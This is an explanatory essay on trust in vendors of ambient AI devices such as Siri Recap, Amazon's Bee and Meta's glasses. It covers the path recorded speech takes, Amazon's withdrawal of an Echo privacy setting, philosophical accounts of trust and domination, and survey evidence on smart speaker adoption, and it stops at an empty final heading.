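# Trust in Technology Companies and the Use of Ambient AI Devices

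## Ambient AI devices and the path their data takes

An ambient AI device senses its surroundings (sound, images or movement) with little or no prompting, and AI models interpret what it senses. Watches, wristbands, glasses, pendants and speakers can all be ambient AI devices. The vendor is the company that sells the device and controls its software and servers. A bystander is anyone the device senses who does not own it. Owners cannot see much of the processing, so they have to rely on what the vendor tells them about it.

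Someone who uses a chatbot app on a phone chooses when to open it and what to type, and knows afterwards what they shared. The owner of an ambient device decides earlier, and that decision covers more. For example, the owner of a new Apple Watch can set its note-taking feature to run "only at work" or "never at night", and the watch then summarises conversations without any further request. These include remarks the owner has forgotten and remarks by people who never saw the settings. The difference between apps and ambient devices is a matter of degree, since apps can also run in the background and some smart glasses take a photo only when the wearer asks for one.

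### What is on sale in late 2026

Smart speakers came first, with Amazon launching its Echo in 2014 and Google following. Both companies' speakers discard sound until their software recognises a "wake word" such as "Alexa", then pass on what follows. Some newer devices have no wake word. Сизов (2026) explains in the Ukrainian news report *Нові пристрої зі штучним інтелектом можуть наражати користувачів на небезпеку* that they can take in speech continuously and extract its meaning without keeping the original sound.

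The Apple Watch Series 12 went on sale on 18 September 2026, starting at $399, and Apple (2026) announced four opt-in listening features for it. Sound Recognition alerts the wearer to sirens or doorbells, and Shazam names songs. Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text, and Siri Recap writes short summaries of the day's conversations. *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the last two reached developers as a beta on 3 November, with no public release date. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026), based on two weeks of testing, concluded that Siri Recap's privacy safeguards limit its usefulness.

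Amazon bought the start-up Bee and has introduced two new devices under that name. The Bee Frontier is a $74.99 band for the wrist or clothing, with two microphones, one button and no display. The $99.99 Bee Eclipse attaches to the back of a phone and was "available soon" as of October (Rao, 2026, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*).

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera and microphones. The company sold seven million smart glasses in 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported, and released a third generation of the Ray-Ban model in September 2026. It also introduced glasses without a camera, starting at $349. TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026) linked them to the privacy backlash against the older glasses.

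Smaller companies sell note-takers and pendants. Plaud's NotePin S clips to a shirt and records meetings for transcription, Pocket makes a recorder the size of a card, and Friend sells an AI necklace that sends its wearer messages about what it picks up.

### One remark, eight stages

In *AI devices that see, listen and record*, CNN reporter Lisa Eadicicco describes wearing Meta's glasses, a Plaud recorder and a Bee Pioneer (the Frontier's predecessor) over several months. At a board game night, she mentioned that she was moving to a new apartment in the fall. A remark like that can pass through as many as eight stages, though few vendors acknowledge all of them.

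| Stage | What the wearer can observe | What the wearer can switch off | What only the vendor knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | A light or an icon | Capture, by button or schedule | Whether the light always matches the microphone |
| Speech detection | Usually nothing | Nothing short of capture itself | How often the software picks up the wrong speech |
| Transcription | The transcript, if the app shows one | Nothing short of capture itself | When the audio really disappears |
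| Cloud model | Summaries, reminders, inferences | Some features and linked accounts | What else the model drew on |
| Storage | The entries in the app | Entries, by deleting them | Backups, logs and other copies |
| Human review | Nothing | A consent switch, if one exists | Who listened, and to what |
| Model training | The wording of a consent switch | Future use | Which data went into which model |
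| Disclosure | The links the wearer set up | Those links | Contractors' access, demands from courts |

The **microphone** turns a voice into a stream of numbers. A Bee starts capturing audio when the wearer presses its button, and a green light shows that capture is on. According to Bee, if the wearer forgets to press the button again, the Pioneer stops after 15 minutes of silence. It may therefore keep capturing audio throughout a long gathering, such as a board game night.

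*Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026) reports an objection from Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business, that the indicator light is more useful to the wearer than to anyone else in the room. Amazon replied by pointing to the automatic shutoff and to reminders that users should ask permission. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues in EPIC's *AI wearables want to remember everything. What happens when we can't forget?* that people may also miss a small light or not know what it means. Social Media Today wrote that some owners of Meta's glasses were reportedly paying hackers to remove the lights, until Meta issued an update. Siri Recap gives bystanders no signal.

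**Speech detection** comes next. A small program separates speech from other noise. On a smart speaker, it listens for the wake word and sometimes detects it when nobody said it. Many earlier lawsuits over voice assistants grew out of such mistakes. Siri Recap has no wake word, which makes the sorting harder. According to Apple, its software uses cues such as how long and how clearly someone speaks to favour the wearer's conversation over the talk of people passing by. The wearer cannot tell how often a stranger's conversation still gets through.

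**Transcription** turns the sound into words, on the device, on a paired phone or on a server. Bee's users can read the transcript, but Siri Recap's users get only a summary. Both companies promise not to keep the audio. Amazon says Bee never stores any, while according to Bee's own site, audio is deleted immediately after processing. These statements are consistent only if holding audio during processing doesn't count as storing it. Deletion also removes the only thing anyone could check a doubtful transcript against. Apple warns that its summaries may leave out or misunderstand important details, and advises people to confirm what matters with those involved.

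At the **cloud model** stage, a large language model on the vendor's servers processes the text. Apple's design sends only a condensed version to the servers, and according to Apple, the company cannot read it. The app usefully reminded Eadicicco to book movers for October. It also displayed a message saying she was anxious about "stability" and her "sense of home", which she was not, and suggested that she photograph a beloved corner of her current place. Amazon responded that these insights can be less precise early on, when the system has little context, and that users can mark them as inaccurate.

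Once an ambient AI system starts drawing inferences, its data includes conclusions about a person's moods or relationships that nobody stated, as well as what people said. Bee can combine conversations with emails, calendar entries and health measurements over months, so a wearer who sees a strange inference cannot easily tell where it came from.

Wearers have more settings for **storage** than for any other stage. Siri Recap users can set summaries to delete automatically after up to seven days. Bee's free plan covers 14 days of memories and summaries, and a subscription at $11.99 a month lifts the limit on recent summaries, which gives Amazon a commercial interest in longer retention. Users of both can also delete entries by hand. This removes the entry from the screen, but its removal from every backup and server log depends on the vendor's engineering and honesty.

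**Human review** means that people, often contractors, listen to or watch users' recordings to check or train AI models. Nothing on the device changes when this happens, and owners of Meta's glasses learned of it only through revelations about the company's contractors. Сизов reports that Apple has said Siri Recap involves no human review. Amazon promises that only the customer can open Bee's transcripts and summaries unless the customer shares them, which would also rule out human review of anything unshared.

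**Model training** uses recordings or transcripts to build the next model, and users usually see it as a setting with a line of explanation. MacRumors' *Three All-New 'Audio Intelligence' Features Arrive With Apple Watch Series 12* (2026) describes one such setting, found in beta software for Apple TV, that asks users to let Apple "collect and use your text and audio interactions" with Siri and Dictation. Turning off a setting like this stops further collection but does not undo the training of a model that has already used the data, and users cannot inspect a model to see whether it was trained on their data.

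**Disclosure** takes the remark outside the company. The wearer starts some of these transfers, for instance by linking Bee to Gmail or Outlook. Others start with a court order, and in the United States a court can forbid the vendor to tell the user about it. Apple stresses that there is no recording to produce, since a vendor cannot hand over what it does not hold. But the summary is on the wearer's phone, and a court can order the wearer to produce it. According to Сизов, Colin Zick, a privacy lawyer at Foley Hoag, says that in some states the wearer may face a greater legal risk than the device's maker, because the other speaker never bought the watch or accepted Apple's terms.

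### Reliance, trust and its three grounds

Reliance means acting on the expectation that someone or something will perform, and it requires no view of their motives. A wearer relies on the battery to last until evening, for example. Trusting a vendor also means accepting vulnerability to it because one expects it to be competent, honest and mindful of one's interests. People can rely on a device without trusting its vendor, as when an employee whose firm records every meeting with a clip-on device thinks poorly of the company behind it but still speaks into it.

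A company is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not people trust it. A start-up that deletes every file on time is trustworthy even if nobody believes it, while a well-liked company with careless contractors is trusted without deserving it. Surveys can measure how much people trust a vendor, but judging whether they should requires examining what the vendor does at the stages its customers cannot see.

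Adoption intention is a person's stated willingness to buy or use a device, not actual purchase or use. Public discussion conflates the two. BNN Bloomberg's *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026), a Reuters story, warns that without public trust, the features that make AI wearables useful could become the barrier to their adoption. It cites lawsuits over Meta's glasses and restrictions at British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon. Yet Meta had sold millions of pairs the year before. These facts do not establish whether the buyers trusted Meta or how many people the backlash kept from buying.

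Much research on trust in companies starts from a model that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995 as *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The last condition fits a listening device well, because the wearer cannot monitor what happens to the sound once it has left the microphone. In the model, trust depends on the truster's general readiness to trust others and on how the truster sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

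The model also separates trust from action. Trust is the willingness to take a risk, and whether a person then takes it depends on how that trust compares with the risk they perceive. Someone who trusts Amazon moderately may therefore wear a Bee to lectures but not to the doctor's. The outcome influences later judgements. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman developed the model for people inside organisations, such as an employee and a manager, so applying it to a customer and a distant corporation stretches it somewhat.

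Ability is skill in a particular domain. The Bee app's misreading of Eadicicco's move was a failure of ability, but it is weak evidence about whether Amazon can keep intruders out of its servers, which takes a different skill.

Benevolence is the belief that the other party wishes the truster well, apart from any profit motive. A vendor gives some sign of benevolence when its device stops recording after a stretch of silence, even though more recordings might improve its models. The sign is ambiguous, because the cut-off also saves battery. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, told Eadicicco that the more such assistants know, the better they can complete tasks for their users. That may well be true, but a company that simply wanted more data would say the same thing.

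Integrity means that the other party holds to principles the truster finds acceptable. For example, a vendor shows integrity when it promises to delete audio after processing and does so even when no outsider would notice a lapse. A company that openly announces it will train models on bedroom conversations, and then does, has kept its word, but a customer who finds the practice unacceptable will not credit it with integrity. Wearers see evidence of a vendor's ability every day in whether its summaries are right, but they cannot tell from using the device whether the vendor has deleted their audio as promised.

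## Why relying on a vendor feels like dependence

Wearers cannot check whether a vendor has deleted their audio, but that alone can't explain why relying on the vendor feels like dependence, since bank customers know just as little about what happens inside their bank.

Relying on a vendor feels like dependence partly because people cannot take back disclosed data the way they can collect jewellery left with a careless friend. Someone who regrets discussing a diagnosis near an AI pendant can delete the entry and switch vendors. Switching protects only later conversations, though, and neither step undoes what the first vendor has already done with the recording.

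An ambient device can also change after the sale, because it runs on software that the vendor updates and servers that the vendor controls, under terms that the vendor can usually rewrite. The vendor itself can be sold. Scientific American's *AI's next battleground is your body* reports that Meta bought Limitless, a start-up with an AI pendant, in December 2025. A customer who had chosen Limitless to keep conversations away from the large platforms would then have been relying on one of them.

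Someone who gives up a Bee Frontier loses the money spent on the band and months of summaries, and has to get used to taking notes again. The loss grows with use, so it is greatest for the people who have told the vendor the most. The vendor may profit from keeping the data, while the wearer bears most of the risk.

### The Echo setting that Amazon withdrew

In 2021 Amazon let owners of some Echo speakers have their requests processed on the device. An accompanying setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", kept spoken commands off Amazon's servers, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device* says the feature eased some of the worry about how companies handle data, though few people knew of it.

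On 14 March 2025 Amazon emailed owners to say the setting would end on 28 March. According to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*, the email apparently went only to people who had switched the setting on. Amazon made no public announcement. KIRO 7 reported Amazon's explanation that its new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". The company added that fewer than 0.03% of Echo users had chosen the setting.

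Amazon moved owners who did nothing from "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" to "Don't save recordings", according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* (2025). Despite its similar name, the new setting gave weaker protection. Recordings of commands had stayed in the house, but now they went to Amazon, and owners had to trust the company not to keep them. Declining to save recordings also switched off personalisation features, according to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025). These included voice ID, which tells members of a household apart, as Jackson (2025) noted in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*. Scharon Harding of Ars Technica, quoted in the blog post *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, wrote that people would have to make concessions to avoid "bricking functionality of already-purchased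 devices".

Amazon has a fair case for the change. Large AI models need more computing power than a cheap speaker has, and the company gave two weeks' notice and moved people to a setting that at least limits storage. But the change covered every Echo, even those whose owners only wanted to set a kitchen timer. Amazon also had money at stake. Popular Science describes Alexa+, the generative version of the assistant, as the latest attempt to profit from a product that had lost $25 billion by 2021. Alexa+ comes with a Prime subscription or costs $19.99 a month.

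The 0.03% figure may mean that most owners did not mind sending their recordings, or that they had never heard of the setting. Either way, Amazon would have lost very few Echo users if everyone who used the setting had given up their speaker in protest. Those people were presumably among the owners who trusted Amazon least with their voices. The setting had let them use an Echo without trusting the company very far, and once it was gone they had to trust Amazon more or stop talking to the speaker.

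### Handing something over

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), defined trust as accepted vulnerability to another party's possible but not expected ill will, or lack of good will. In this account a person always trusts someone with something, as an Echo owner trusts Amazon with what the household says to the speaker. The trusted party needs some discretion because nobody can spell out in advance everything that good care involves. That discretion also lets the party pass off an abuse as an honest judgement.

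Baier gives the example of friendly postmen in Greek villages and small Austrian towns, who would tell Baier what the mail said as they handed it over. Because they took an interest, they knew when Baier had moved and delivered to the new address without instructions. A postman who took that interest could also have used what he learned for blackmail. The Bee app that reminded Eadicicco to book movers is useful and risky for much the same reason, because it keeps track of its user's private affairs.

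Baier also imagined a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. Even if the motive is kind, the babysitter has taken charge of more than the parents handed over. Someone who wears a Bee to keep track of errands and then reads in the app that they are anxious about their home has a similar complaint, even if no data ever leaks.

For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his regular walks. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but they could not have accused him of letting them down. An Echo that mishears a request likewise disappoints its owner, while a vendor that secretly keeps recordings it promised to delete betrays the customer. Amazon's withdrawal of the setting falls somewhere between the two. Amazon told the affected users before removing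 it, and nothing suggests that it failed to work until then. Owners who took the setting as a sign that Amazon cared whether their voices left the house could still reasonably feel let down.

Under the test Baier proposed, a trusting relationship is morally decent if it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. If a vendor relies on customers never opening the settings menu, the relationship fails, because a customer who learned this would probably open the menu. It passes if the vendor relies on customers liking its summaries. The test is harder to apply to what customers rely on. A customer may be counting mainly on the vendor's fear of fines and bad publicity, and Baier would find that kind of reliance troubling between spouses. But she allowed that fear has a proper place in some relationships, such as the public's with the police, and a company that knows its customers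 count on its fear of regulators has no obvious reason to behave worse.

The weak point of this account is its reliance on good will. Baier listed firms among the parties people can trust in her 1986 paper, but later conceded, as the philosopher Katherine Hawley notes in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), that an account built on good will does not easily apply to organisations. It is hard to say what good will would mean in a company with hundreds of thousands of employees, few of whom have heard of any particular customer.

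### Whether anyone can trust a company

As Bennett (2023) explains in *Trusting groups*, Hawley held that to trust people to do something is to believe that they have committed to doing it, and to rely on them to follow through. Her own view did not require good will. Someone who brings no lunch because they expect a colleague to pack too much is only relying on the colleague, who never agreed to feed anyone. If the colleague promises to bring them lunch tomorrow, the reliance becomes trust.

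This seems to suit companies, since they make written promises all the time. Yet Hawley doubted that people need the idea of a trustworthy company as well as that of a reliable one. Hawley compared a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. It makes no sense to resent the machine for a wrong reading, but people can resent those who designed, ran or neglected it, even without knowing their names, just as a homeowner resents whoever sprayed graffiti on the front door. On this view, a wearer who discovers that a vendor kept audio the wearer had deleted should be angry with the executives and engineers responsible. The wearer wants the company itself to delete audio reliably.

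Hawley thought this loses little, partly because people can demand that institutions be reliable in the matters that concern them. But Hawley said people can make this demand "at least" of public institutions. Amazon isn't one, and the Echo owners could not require it to keep the setting.

Bennett accepts that resentment towards a company may be misplaced but argues that people can still trust one. A company can take on commitments, for example by signing a contract or by running a factory under pollution rules. It can also act on those commitments and respond when others give it reasons. Trust in a company is not always just trust in its staff. A customer can stay confident in a firm after its managers change, or expect a firm full of decent people to fail because it is badly organised. Bennett also argues that trust depends on why the company acts. Someone may rely on drug companies to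 develop a vaccine quickly because the companies want the profit, without trusting them. A wearer could likewise rely on a vendor to delete audio because storage is expensive, and would have reason to worry when storage got cheaper.

Bennett's view seems to fit ambient devices better, because wearers have to plan for circumstances that no past performance covers. A record of deleting data promptly is evidence of how the vendor operates now, but it doesn't show what the company will do after a takeover or a bad year. To judge that, a customer needs some idea of which obligations the company considers binding.

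Unless Amazon promised to keep the Echo's privacy setting, it broke no commitment in Hawley's sense by withdrawing it. In a doctoral thesis on trustworthiness in business, Clark (2024) argues more broadly that an obligation arises when one party offers its reliability to another as a reason to act. If Amazon used the setting to persuade people to put a microphone in the kitchen, then those who bought an Echo on that basis have a claim that the fine print does not settle. This applies only to buyers who knew about the setting when they decided, and most owners probably did not.

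### Power that the vendor may never use

Baier and Hawley both ask how the trusted party behaves. Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts from what that party could do. One agent dominates another in some choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice at will, whether or not it ever does. Interfering includes removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out on politics. Even if the employer lets the worker speak, the worker does so by permission. The idea goes back to Roman law, under which the slave of an indulgent master was still a slave.

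On this account, Echo owners depended on Amazon well before March 2025. Since 2021 they had been keeping their recordings at home only because Amazon allowed it, and the email made that clear. Pettit adds that people can live under such power without knowing it, and that those who discover it later are right to think they were less free at the time. His point applies to the Echo because its owners never see most of what happens to their data.

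Pettit's view also conflicts with Baier's. Her later lecture *Trust* describes people who trust as willing to remain within another's power. A kind and careful vendor would satisfy Baier, but Pettit would still ask what would stop the vendor if it ceased to be kind.

Pettit counts such a power as a serious wrong only when it reaches what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a good life in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs and communicating with others. Talking freely at home qualifies, but choosing between settings on a speaker hardly does. A vendor that could disclose a private conversation, or lose control of it, can leave people worse off for having spoken. So the argument from domination gives the Echo owners little support if they are complaining about a missing menu item, and rather more if they have begun to watch what they say at home.

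Checks on the vendor matter too. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", under which people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social norms or the prospect of losing face can sometimes provide that protection without help from the law. Privacy law, courts and bad publicity constrain vendors, and legal duties of loyalty would constrain them further. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power even where it does not interfere with them. This is too sweeping for vendors that can be sued, but more persuasive about storage and human review, where a lapse may go undiscovered and so never reach a court.

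*Does a Mugger Dominate?* objects that defining domination as merely the capacity to interfere makes it far too broad, since almost anyone could rob a passer-by. The objection has less force in the case of a vendor, which has ongoing access to everyone in a household. Niko Kolodny, whose views Pettit's paper discusses, argues that the real wrong is being placed below another person in a hierarchy. Kolodny thinks such a hierarchy can exist only between individual human beings, so it could not exist between a customer and Amazon. On that view, wearers may have a complaint about being subject to an outside power, but not about being treated as the company's inferiors.

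### When people stop checking

Few wearers feel dominated by the vendor, and most probably don't think about it at all. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, treats this as a form of trust, in which people rely on something while putting its reliability out of mind, as climbers do with a rope and walkers with the ground. Nguyen and a spouse keep a shopping list in a Google document, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it without wondering who added what. This lets each of them change what the other buys, and Google could do the same by adding or deleting items.

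Nguyen argues that because people have limited attention, they have to build outside things into their own thinking, and can do so only if they stop checking them. When such a thing fails, the shock is like discovering that one's memory is going, which is why people speak of being betrayed by objects that have no obligations to them. Ambient devices encourage this unquestioning reliance more than most products because their appeal is that the wearer can forget about them. Someone who reads a device's summary of a meeting instead of remembering it is, in effect, relying on the vendor for part of their memory.

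Nguyen argues that trusting an object does not always mean trusting its maker. A climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know how people have used it, not what the manufacturer intended. The two kinds of trust are harder to separate for connected devices. An update can change an Echo overnight without leaving visible signs, like a rope's frayed fibres, for its owner to inspect. The owner's habit of not checking, formed under one version of the software, carries over to the next. Nguyen thinks people could not live without this unquestioning attitude, but warns against adopting it too readily.

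### Using a device without trusting its vendor

Trusting vendors more is not a good remedy for the discomfort of depending on them, by the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him, and it ruined them. O'Neill instead recommends "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", which requires judging how trustworthy someone is in a particular matter. In a Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill adds that badly placed trust is useful mainly to people who dupe others.

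By this standard, a rise in public trust in Amazon or Meta is not good in itself. O'Neill also says, in a lecture on a University of Cambridge website, that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete, and that they need not trust where they have proof. The Echo setting was a partial guarantee. Owners no longer had to trust Amazon's storage, but they still had to take the company's word that the setting worked. A wearer who has seen good summaries but no evidence about deletion has grounds to trust the vendor with summaries and to withhold trust on deletion.

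People can use a product without trusting the company that makes it. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) call one version of this digital resignation, in which people want to control the information that companies have about them but feel unable to do so. They regard it as a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage the sense of helplessness. Some of the people who had used the setting that Amazon withdrew may have concluded that looking for another was a waste of time. In *Data disaffection*, Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025) develop the idea further, describing a shared feeling, which institutions cultivate, that the accumulation of data is inevitable.

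Baier made a similar observation in 1986. People in an unjust system often have no choice but to leave what they value within reach of those they distrust, so they act as if they trusted them. Owners who trust a vendor, owners who are resigned to depending on it, and owners who have never thought about it all leave the speaker plugged in, so sales figures can't be used to tell them apart.

Draper and Turow proposed a framework for studying resignation, but it doesn't establish how much of the use of ambient devices resignation explains. Resignation probably explains less about the use of pendants, which nobody needs and few people own, than about the use of features added to equipment people already have. Someone who bought a watch for fitness tracking, or whose employer records every meeting, has less room to refuse than someone deciding whether to buy a Bee.

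### People who never chose the vendor

Bystanders depend on a vendor they did not choose and may not be able to name. Unlike the wearer, they did not see the price or accept the terms, they don't get the summaries, and they cannot open the app to delete what they said. Scientific American describes the resistance to AI wearables as partly "a crisis of consent", because anyone who wears one draws the people nearby into the wearer's data stream.

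Baier's account of trust fits the bystander's relation to the device's owner, but not to the vendor. Baier observed that people in a dark street or a quiet library trust strangers to leave them alone, after a quick look round. A dinner guest can size up a friend in this way and decide that the friend will not gossip, but cannot size up the company behind the friend's wristband. The friend's discretion does not protect the guest if the vendor is careless. On Hawley's view, a bystander may have nothing to trust the vendor to do, since the vendor makes its promises to its customers. By Bennett's reasoning about factories, however, a company that operates under privacy law takes on commitments to the people the law protects, whether or not they have bought anything. Pettit's account requires no promise or purchase, and it fits the bystander best. A vendor holding a recording of someone who never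 agreed to it has power over that person, who had no say in granting it.

People who confide in a friend have always risked having the story repeated, but they know the friend and can confront that person, and the friend's memory of it fades. People who talk near an ambient AI device also depend on the company's security, its future owners and how it interprets a court order.

Bystanders have some collective power because they can make wearers feel unwelcome. Cinemas and bars banned people wearing Google Glass, the camera glasses of the early 2010s. When the start-up Friend spent more than $1 million advertising its pendant on the New York subway, people wrote "surveillance tool" on the posters. This pressure falls on all wearers, including those with strong reasons to use the devices. Smart glasses can caption conversations for people with hearing loss and read signs aloud to people with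 impaired vision. Captions need to last only as long as the conversation, so bystanders have a stronger objection to a vendor that stores or reuses their words than to a device that keeps nothing.

### Banks, airlines and walking away

A sceptic can reply that all of this is ordinary. Airline passengers do not inspect the engines and bank customers cannot see the ledgers, and airlines and banks both change their terms and make money from the people who rely on them. Baier remarked that people put their safety in the hands of pilots and doctors with hardly any sense of recklessness. The sceptic can add that buying an AI pendant is optional.

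Customers' ignorance, changing terms and a vendor's profit motive are normal in commerce and do not show that a vendor has wronged anyone. But relying on a vendor differs from relying on a bank or a pilot in how failures come to light and whether anyone can repair them. A missing sum shows up on a bank statement, and the bank can put it back. A plane crash is public. Baier thought the best reason for confidence in someone's care is that the thing at stake matters to them too, and a pilot on board wants to land safely as much as the passengers do. A vendor's employees do not have their own private conversations at stake when they handle a customer's file. The company shares some of the risk because a scandal would hurt it, but only if the lapse becomes known.

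The contrast is weaker with email providers, phone networks and hospitals, which also hold intimate material that nobody can take back once it leaks. Ambient devices add to that older problem by collecting speech that nobody decided to send, some of it from people who are not customers.

In *Exit Left*, Robert Taylor argues that the ability to leave is the best protection against arbitrary power, whether a spouse, an employer or an official holds it. Taylor calls for open and competitive markets, and for people to have the information and money they need to leave. Buyers of ambient devices have a fair amount of choice before a purchase. Several companies compete, some of the products are cheap, and someone who dislikes cameras can buy glasses without one. Buyers have less choice afterward, as the Echo owners found. A customer who cannot see whether a vendor deletes audio also does not know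 when to leave or whether the next vendor is any better. A bystander has no account to close, and can only go home or ask the wearer to take the device off.

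## How much trust matters when people decide to buy

Someone can distrust a vendor and still buy its device if the device seems useful enough. Researchers call this weighing of benefits against risks the privacy calculus. *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox*, a systematic review of 179 studies by Herriger, Merlo and colleagues, describes it as one of the main explanations of why people share data they say they want to protect.

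### The privacy calculus

In its simplest form, a person buys a device if

B > p × L

B is the benefit the person expects, minus the price. L is the loss if the vendor mishandles their data, and p is how likely they think that is. Trust lowers p. Someone who thinks a vendor is competent expects fewer data breaches, and someone who thinks it is honest expects less misuse by the vendor itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI pendant is worth B = 100 to a buyer, who puts the harm from a leaked or misused conversation at L = 1,000. If the buyer believes the probability of that harm, p, is 0.05, the expected harm is 50 and the purchase makes sense. If a scandal raises the buyer's estimate of p to 0.15, the expected harm is 150 and the buyer refuses, although the pendant is as useful as before. The tipping point is p = B/L, or 0.10.

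Many other people would decide just as they did before the scandal. With L at 1,000, it changes the decision only for people whose benefit lies between 50 and 150. Someone who needs captions to follow a conversation might put B at 200 and buy anyway, while someone who puts it at 40 would not have bought even before the scandal. If few people fall between 50 and 150, a scandal could seriously damage trust but barely reduce sales. The vendor could also win back the lost buyer without regaining any trust, by making the pendant cheaper or more useful, or by keeping less data so that a lapse does less harm. If L fell to 600, the expected harm at p = 0.15 would be 90, and that buyer would again decide to buy.

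### Trust as a threshold

The claim that trust is a precondition of use is stronger. It implies that, beyond some level of distrust, a person will refuse a device no matter what it offers. Suppose someone refuses any device for which p is above 0.10. The table compares that person with someone who decides by the calculus alone, with L still at 1,000.

| Benefit (B) | Believed probability of harm (p) | Expected harm (p × L) | Calculus only | Calculus plus a threshold at p = 0.10 |
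|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 50 | Buys | Buys |
| 40 | 0.05 | 50 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 100 | 0.15 | 150 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 200 | 0.15 | 150 | Buys | Refuses |

Someone who weighs trust against a device's benefits and someone who won't buy without a minimum level of trust behave differently only when a distrusted device is very useful. To tell which description fits real buyers, researchers therefore need to study people with low trust and vary what they stand to gain. If buyers weigh trust against benefits, some of these people will buy once the device is useful or cheap enough, but none will if trust is a precondition.

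Trust thresholds probably differ from person to person, so sales across a population would rise gradually with trust, as they would under the calculus. This makes the two explanations hard to tell apart from population averages. The best evidence would come from making the same people a series of better and better offers and recording whether those who refuse at first ever accept. A survey that measures trust and ownership once cannot provide that evidence, but it can refute the simplest version of the threshold claim, that nobody uses a device without trusting its vendor, if it finds owners who don't trust theirs.

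People in the industry rarely say whether they see trust as one attraction among several, as in the calculus, or as a threshold. Jay Kim of Samsung's mobile division told Reuters, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, that the winning devices will make interaction "more natural, useful and trusted", which lists trust alongside other attractions. The same story warns that failing to win public trust could block adoption, which sounds more like a threshold.

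### Early evidence from smart speakers

*Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) reports interviews from the summer of 2017 with 17 smart speaker users and 17 non-users who had considered getting a speaker and decided against it. The study excluded non-users whose main reason was price. Nine of the non-users saw too little use for a speaker. The other eight refused on privacy grounds, and most of these did not trust the companies to stick to their terms of service.

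Some of the eight talked as if they were doing the calculus. One weighed the benefits against "a perceived loss of privacy". Another considered using a network firewall to check what the speaker sent, but decided that the extra work was not worth it. For that person, distrust added to the work of owning a speaker, because the device would need monitoring. A third felt strongly about privacy and would not buy a speaker but might accept a free one, though "probably I shouldn't". Someone with a true threshold would have refused the free one too. A few others were certain that they would never have a speaker at home, which could mean that they had a threshold or simply that they put L very high.

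The users had given the tradeoff less thought. Only two of the 17 had weighed the privacy risks and decided the convenience was worth them. Nine more accepted the tradeoff when the interviewers raised it, and six had either not noticed it or avoided thinking about it. One said they had never thought of a smart speaker "as having anything to do with privacy" until the interview. The privacy calculus doesn't describe these people well, and neither does the idea that trust was a condition they checked before buying.

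Liao, Vitak and colleagues measured the link between trust and ownership in *Understanding the Role of Privacy and Trust in Intelligent Personal Assistant Adoption*. In January 2018 they surveyed 1,160 staff at two American universities. Four questions asked how confident people were, on a scale from 1 to 5, that voice assistants handled data safely, for example that the microphones never came on without the user's direct action. Average confidence was low, at 1.94, yet 29% owned an Amazon or Google speaker. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 31% higher odds of owning one, after the researchers allowed for age, income, digital skills and privacy concerns.

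Confidence mattered more for intentions. Of the 816 people without a speaker, 52% were sure they would not buy one, 6.5% expected to buy one within a year, and the rest were undecided. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of being a likely buyer rather than a firm refuser by 2.14. Starting from roughly the survey's ratio of 11 likely buyers to 89 refusers, one more point would correspond to about 21 to 79. The difference is large, but the estimate is rough because only about 53 people were likely buyers. Experience with similar products was also strongly linked to intentions, as people who did not use the assistant on their phone had about one-eighth the odds of being likely buyers.

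When people gave their own reasons, trust seemed to matter much less. Liao and colleagues asked 425 people why they did not use, or had stopped using, the assistant on their phone. Only 28 (7%) gave privacy or distrust as their main reason. Most found the assistant useless or awkward. By contrast, *Privacy Concerns Rise Significantly as 1 in 3 Consumers Cite It* (2020), a trade site's report on a survey of more than 1,000 American adults, found that a third gave privacy as a reason for not having a smart speaker. In 2018, privacy had been a distant fourth among the reasons given.

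These figures differ partly because the researchers asked different people different things. A phone assistant comes free on a phone people already carry everywhere, so refusing it protects their privacy less than keeping a new microphone out of their home. A person can also have several reasons for not buying but only one main reason. Lau and colleagues' figure of eight in 17 is higher still because they screened out people who mainly objected to the price.

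### Newer surveys of AI companies and wearables

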